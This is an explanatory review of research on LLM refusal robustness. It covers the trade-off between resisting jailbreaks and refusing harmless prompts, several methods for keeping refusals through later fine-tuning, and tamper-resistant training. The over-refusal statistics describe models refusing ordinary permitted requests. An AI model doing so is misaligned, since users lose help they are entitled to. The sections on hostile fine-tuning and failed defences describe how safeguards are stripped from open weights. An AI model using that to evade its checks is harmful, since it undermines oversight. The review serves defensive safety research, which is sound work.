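A model that refuses everything will resist every attack, so a gain in safety means little unless we also know how often the model refuses harmless prompts. The table compares methods on two models. Only rows for the same model are comparable, because the Llama rows count attacks per conversation, the Gemini rows count them per prompt, and the two sets used different harmless prompts. Li and colleagues compared TRACE with W-DOOR, an earlier training method.

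| Model | Training | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 59.9% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | W-DOOR | 59.3% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TRACE, milder setting | 31.3% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TRACE, default setting | 27.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Matching activations | 38.1% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Matching replies | 5.7% | 24.5% |

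W-DOOR doubled the number of harmless prompts the model refused but barely improved safety in conversation, so caution alone doesn't make a model resist pressure. TRACE's milder setting led to about as many refusals of harmless prompts as W-DOOR, but it halved the number of successful attacks.

Whether TRACE's default setting is worth its extra refusals depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that a million conversations include 1,000 attacks, and that one in 50 of the rest contains a harmless question like those in XSTest. Compared with the original model, the milder setting would prevent about 285 successful attacks and cause about 1,330 wrong refusals, or about 5 for each attack prevented. The default setting would prevent only about 42 more attacks and cause about 1,000 more wrong refusals, or about 24 for each additional attack prevented. That might be worthwhile for questions about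 weapons but not for questions about medicines.

Better training can improve how a model handles unsafe requests while also reducing unnecessary refusals. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also describes Astra as more robust, "including across longer trajectories".

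OpenAI says it has also trained Astra to refuse more readily with users flagged as a possible high risk. This limits the extra refusals to a few people, which is sensible if the flags are accurate but unfair to anyone wrongly flagged.

The XSTest figures come from single prompts, so they may not capture unnecessary refusals that appear only in long conversations. A model that learns to treat persistence as suspicious could start refusing harmless questions from someone who is just stubborn, or who mentioned something alarming earlier. Researchers could test for this by asking the same harmless questions before and after the safety training, each time in an empty conversation, after a long friendly one and after a long argument.

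## Making refusals hold through further training

Even if a developer makes a model's refusals last through long conversations, the next round of fine-tuning can remove them. How hard this is to prevent depends on who does the fine-tuning. A hospital that adapts a model to medical questions wants it to keep refusing harmful requests, so it will use any method that helps. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights to remove its refusals won't use those methods.

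The hospital's problem, accidental loss of refusals, is much easier to solve than deliberate removal. Several methods prevent most of the accidental loss, often with only slightly worse performance on the new task, while defences against deliberate removal have mostly failed when outsiders tested them. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers is largely in the hospital's position, even if a customer is malicious, because the company controls the training.

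### Mixing safety examples into the new data

The most common protection is to add safety examples to the new training data. If they make up a share r of the mixture, training in effect minimises

task error + [r / (1 − r)] · safety error

When r is 10%, the safety error counts for about a ninth as much as the task error. Even a small share of safety examples can help, because they counteract weight updates from the new task that would weaken refusals.

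Companies rarely publish a model's original refusal training data, even when they publish the weights, so it usually can't be reused in further training. Fang, Zhou and Chen (*GR-SAP*, 2026) instead had each model write its own examples. They prompted the model to generate safety-related requests, removed duplicates and irrelevant or garbled ones, and collected the model's replies to the rest. A second model flagged the unsafe replies, usually fewer than 10%, and the researchers corrected these instead of deleting them.

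They then fine-tuned four models on five harmless tasks, including mathematics and medical questions, with 10% safety data in the mixture. The table gives the average share of harmful replies afterwards.

| Model | No safety data | Model's own safety data | Public BeaverTails data | Average change in task accuracy with the model's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 0.95% | 0.50% | 14.0% | −0.2 points |
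| Llama 3 8B | 6.3% | 0.6% | 31.6% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4% | 10.7% | 42.2% | −0.2 points |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5% | 13.7% | 43.4% | −3.2 points |

Test scores fell only slightly, except for Mistral's, which fell about nine points on a test of what pronouns refer to and four on medical questions. OLMo2 is the only one of the four models whose original safety data is public, and the examples it generated itself worked about as well as that data.

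Fang and colleagues say the method preserves the original alignment, but for Llama 3 it looks more like new refusal training. Mixing in the model's uncorrected replies barely helped, and 5.9% of its replies after fine-tuning were still harmful. Leaving out the unsafe replies lowered the figure to 5.0%, and correcting them lowered it to 0.6%. On one test, the model ended up much safer than it had been before fine-tuning, so it was evidently learning to refuse requests it used to answer.

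Poor safety data can be worse than none, as the BeaverTails column shows. *DataRx* (2026) also found that models became less safe as the share of BeaverTails examples rose, whereas a few examples from another public dataset, Aegis, greatly reduced successful attacks. But Aegis made OLMo2 slightly less safe in the experiments by Fang and colleagues.

Choosing the examples carefully seems to matter most when there are few of them. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), 150 examples chosen to show refusals across many kinds of harm lowered a harmfulness score from 2.37 to 1.19, while 150 random examples lowered it to 1.48. With 500 examples, attacks succeeded 7.8% of the time when the examples were chosen carefully and 8.7% when they were chosen at random. Without safety data, the estimated success rate was 58%.

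A larger share of safety data can also make a model less safe. When Fang and colleagues raised it from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's harmful replies on one test rose from 0.9% to 8.1% after mathematics training. They attribute the rise to noise in the extra data. The corrected replies may also have run out, so the larger mixture contained proportionally fewer of them. *DataRx* reports that safer models generally refused more harmless requests, which Fang and colleagues did not measure.

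### Screening out risky examples

Developers can also leave out the training examples most likely to weaken refusals. A filter for toxic text won't find these examples, because they look harmless. Wang and colleagues had tracked how harmless fine-tuning moves a model's weights in a "danger" direction. They used the same idea to score individual examples.

For each example, they calculate how one training step on it would change every weight matrix m being trained, and scale that change to length 1. Calling the result uₘ, the risk score is

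risk = Σₘ (uₘ · dₘ − uₘ · sₘ)

where dₘ and sₘ are the danger and safety directions for that matrix. If uₘ · dₘ is 0.3 and uₘ · sₘ is 0.1, the matrix adds 0.2 to the score. The scaling is important because very short answers produce large changes to the weights without being especially risky.

To test the scores, the researchers ranked examples from Dolly and Alpaca and took five groups of 1,000, from the riskiest to the safest. They trained a separate copy of each of three models on each group. On Dolly, Qwen3-8B gave harmful replies to 71.3% of harmful requests after training on the riskiest group and 2.6% after training on the safest. The damage fell with each safer group in 10 of 12 comparisons. Scores calculated with this model also ranked the groups correctly for a version four times as large, so developers might be able to use a smaller model to screen data for a larger one with less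 compute.

The count of 10 out of 12 probably overstates how well the scores predict damage. The scores depend on which saved version of the model they start from, and Wang and colleagues sometimes switched versions when their preferred one predicted the damage poorly. A much simpler method, in which an existing reward model rates the safety of each example, was fairly close to the new scores at separating the riskiest and safest groups. The average gap between those groups was 43.8 percentage points, compared with 49.9 for the new scores.

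They report no accuracy on the new tasks, so it is unclear how much screening lowers it. The loss could be considerable. If the danger direction partly represents answering any question directly, the riskiest examples may also be the ones that best teach a model to be helpful.

### Protecting the refusal directions

RefusalGuard, the method that Asif and Amiri propose, keeps all the training data but limits what the model can learn from it. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts small added modules that edit the activations in chosen layers. Before training starts, the researchers find the refusal directions in each of those layers. If a module changes an activation from h to h′, the training minimises

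task error + λ · average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

where P keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose activations had two entries and refusal depended only on the first. An edit of (0.1, 2) would cost 0.01λ, while an edit of (2, 0.1) would cost 4λ. The model can therefore change freely in every other direction. The penalty that Liu and colleagues used during self-training works on a similar principle.

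One experiment closely resembles the hospital's situation. After ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 33–38% of requests across three safety tests. With RefusalGuard, they succeeded on 4–5%, and accuracy on the medical questions was 77.5% instead of 79.2%. The results for mathematics and general instructions were similar.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the ordinary run used a different training method without the added modules. But Asif and Amiri also varied the penalty by itself. Without it, the attack success rate per request was 41%. Setting λ to 0.1 brought the rate down to 12% and lowered task performance by less than one point. Raising λ to 0.5 brought the rate down to 7%, the same as before fine-tuning, and lowered task performance by about three points.

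Protecting refusals reduced performance more when the training data was harmful. Ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 69–75% under ordinary fine-tuning. RefusalGuard kept the rate at or below 2%, but the model scored nine points lower on school mathematics than the one with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Building resistance into the weights

Someone who wants to remove the refusals can ignore all of this, so any protection against that has to be in the weights before the developer releases them. Tamper-resistant training is meant to build it in. TAR, a well-known method proposed in 2024, simulates an attack by repeatedly fine-tuning the model towards harmful behaviour, then adjusts the starting weights so that the same attack would work less well. A second training objective protects the model's ordinary abilities.

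Other proposals from the same period work on the model's activations. Circuit breaking trains the model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations, while harmless text still does. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations to provoke bad behaviour and teaches the model to behave well anyway.

Tamper-resistant models have done much worse in independent tests than in their developers' own. According to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), developers often reported that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but independent testers found that the best defences withstood only several hundred.

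Developers can easily overrate a defence if they test it against only a few attacks with fixed settings. Hossain and colleagues tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, five of them with published defences, and tried 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. They counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test, because an attacker has little use for a model that has lost its knowledge. A judge rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how willing, specific and convincing they were. For every model, at least one attack produced an average rating above 0.74.

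TAR was the most resistant of the published defences, lowering the worst rating for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to about 0.76. But TAR seriously damaged the model even before any attack, cutting its score on the general-knowledge test from about 45% to about 18%. Most of the drop came from wrong answers rather than badly formatted ones. When the researchers applied TAR to three models themselves, it helped one slightly and the other two not at all.

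These defences might still be useful against weaker threats. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of its data harmful, a carefully tuned defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's rating from 0.56 to 0.07. This weaker attack is closer to what an honest developer would do by accident with a few bad examples. Booster made almost no difference against the full attack.

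Refusals are hard to preserve through further training because refusal training leaves the harmful knowledge in the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that safeguards that leave this knowledge in place remain vulnerable even to methods that involve no further training.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Developers can avoid that difficulty by never teaching the model the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from pretraining data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A keyword list cleared about 92% of the documents, and the stricter version of the filter removed the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of pretraining and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering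 used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences in the comparison could withstand.

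Filtering reduces the harm that follows when refusals fail, because a model that agrees to help with a weapon can't give much help if it never learned how. It doesn't make refusals last longer. O'Brien and colleagues skipped formal instruction training, so their experiments didn't test refusals.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information, however, when someone put it in their context, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped here, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. A larger model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology it has learned, and experiments on models of this size can't rule that out.

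Filtering also only helps prevent harms that depend on specialised knowledge. A chatbot can encourage a distressed user's suicidal thoughts without such knowledge, so removing documents about weapons would not prevent the failures that OpenAI described in long conversations.

### Teaching values earlier

Developers could also use early training to add good behaviour. If models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, as the theory of elasticity holds, values taught then should outlast values added at the end of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining with alignment in mind improved base models, which still showed substantially less misalignment after post-training.

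A cheaper option is midtraining, which comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model trains on many documents that describe the rules or character it should have. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reviews conflicting evidence on whether the effect lasts. Anthropic researchers found that training on documents about a constitution improved behaviour in new situations, and that this improvement could survive reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers found that such effects tended to disappear when they trained the model to reason. Another group found weaker effects when a model had to resist active pressure, which a persistent user also applies.

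Baines and colleagues ran their own test with an invented task in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. They midtrained one copy of a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens, including documents about dispatchers who follow a fairness charter. Another copy's midtraining documents described dispatchers who pick the cheapest crews. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so the examples gave no reason to prefer either rule.

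In later tests where the two rules conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This difference came from midtraining, because fine-tuning had left open which rule to follow. But when 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the first copy followed the charter only 13% of the time.

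The effect of midtraining on the charter also depended on the type of later training. In a smaller model, it raised the share of charter choices by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

Choosing crews is very different from refusing harmful requests, so these percentages don't carry over, but the pattern is still informative. Midtraining worked well when the later data was neutral and poorly when a little of it contradicted what midtraining had taught. A hospital's question-and-answer data may well be neutral about harmful requests, but a small number of chat logs in which users talked a model out of its refusals might undo a lot of earlier teaching.

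### Retesting after every change

The copy that followed the charter only 13% of the time could still state the charter's rules, and it endorsed them in conversation about as readily as the copy that followed them 90% of the time. So a developer can't check a fine-tuned model by asking what it would refuse, and has to test it with actual harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues point out that safety tests often cover only the original model.

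Developers should retest the model after every change to the weights, even when the new data looks harmless, by giving the old and new versions the same harmful and harmless requests. Testing several times during training is better than testing once at the end, because the damage can come early or late. When Fang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on mathematics without safety data, its rate of harmful replies on one test rose from 10.5% to 21.5% in the first 3,000 steps, then only to 22.9% by step 7,000. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B lost most of its safety later in training. Developers who catch the decline early enough can return to an earlier copy or repair the model with a few refusal examples.

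If a model refuses all 300 varied harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate on such requests is probably below 1%, but that may still be too high for a long conversation. In the invented Bayesian example, if fine-tuning raised the prior from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the model would reach even odds after about 14 exchanges instead of 18. It would still have about a 74% chance of passing the 300-request test. Fang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Asif and Amiri measured safety with single requests, so we don't yet know whether refusals that survive fine-tuning last as long under repeated prompting as they did before.
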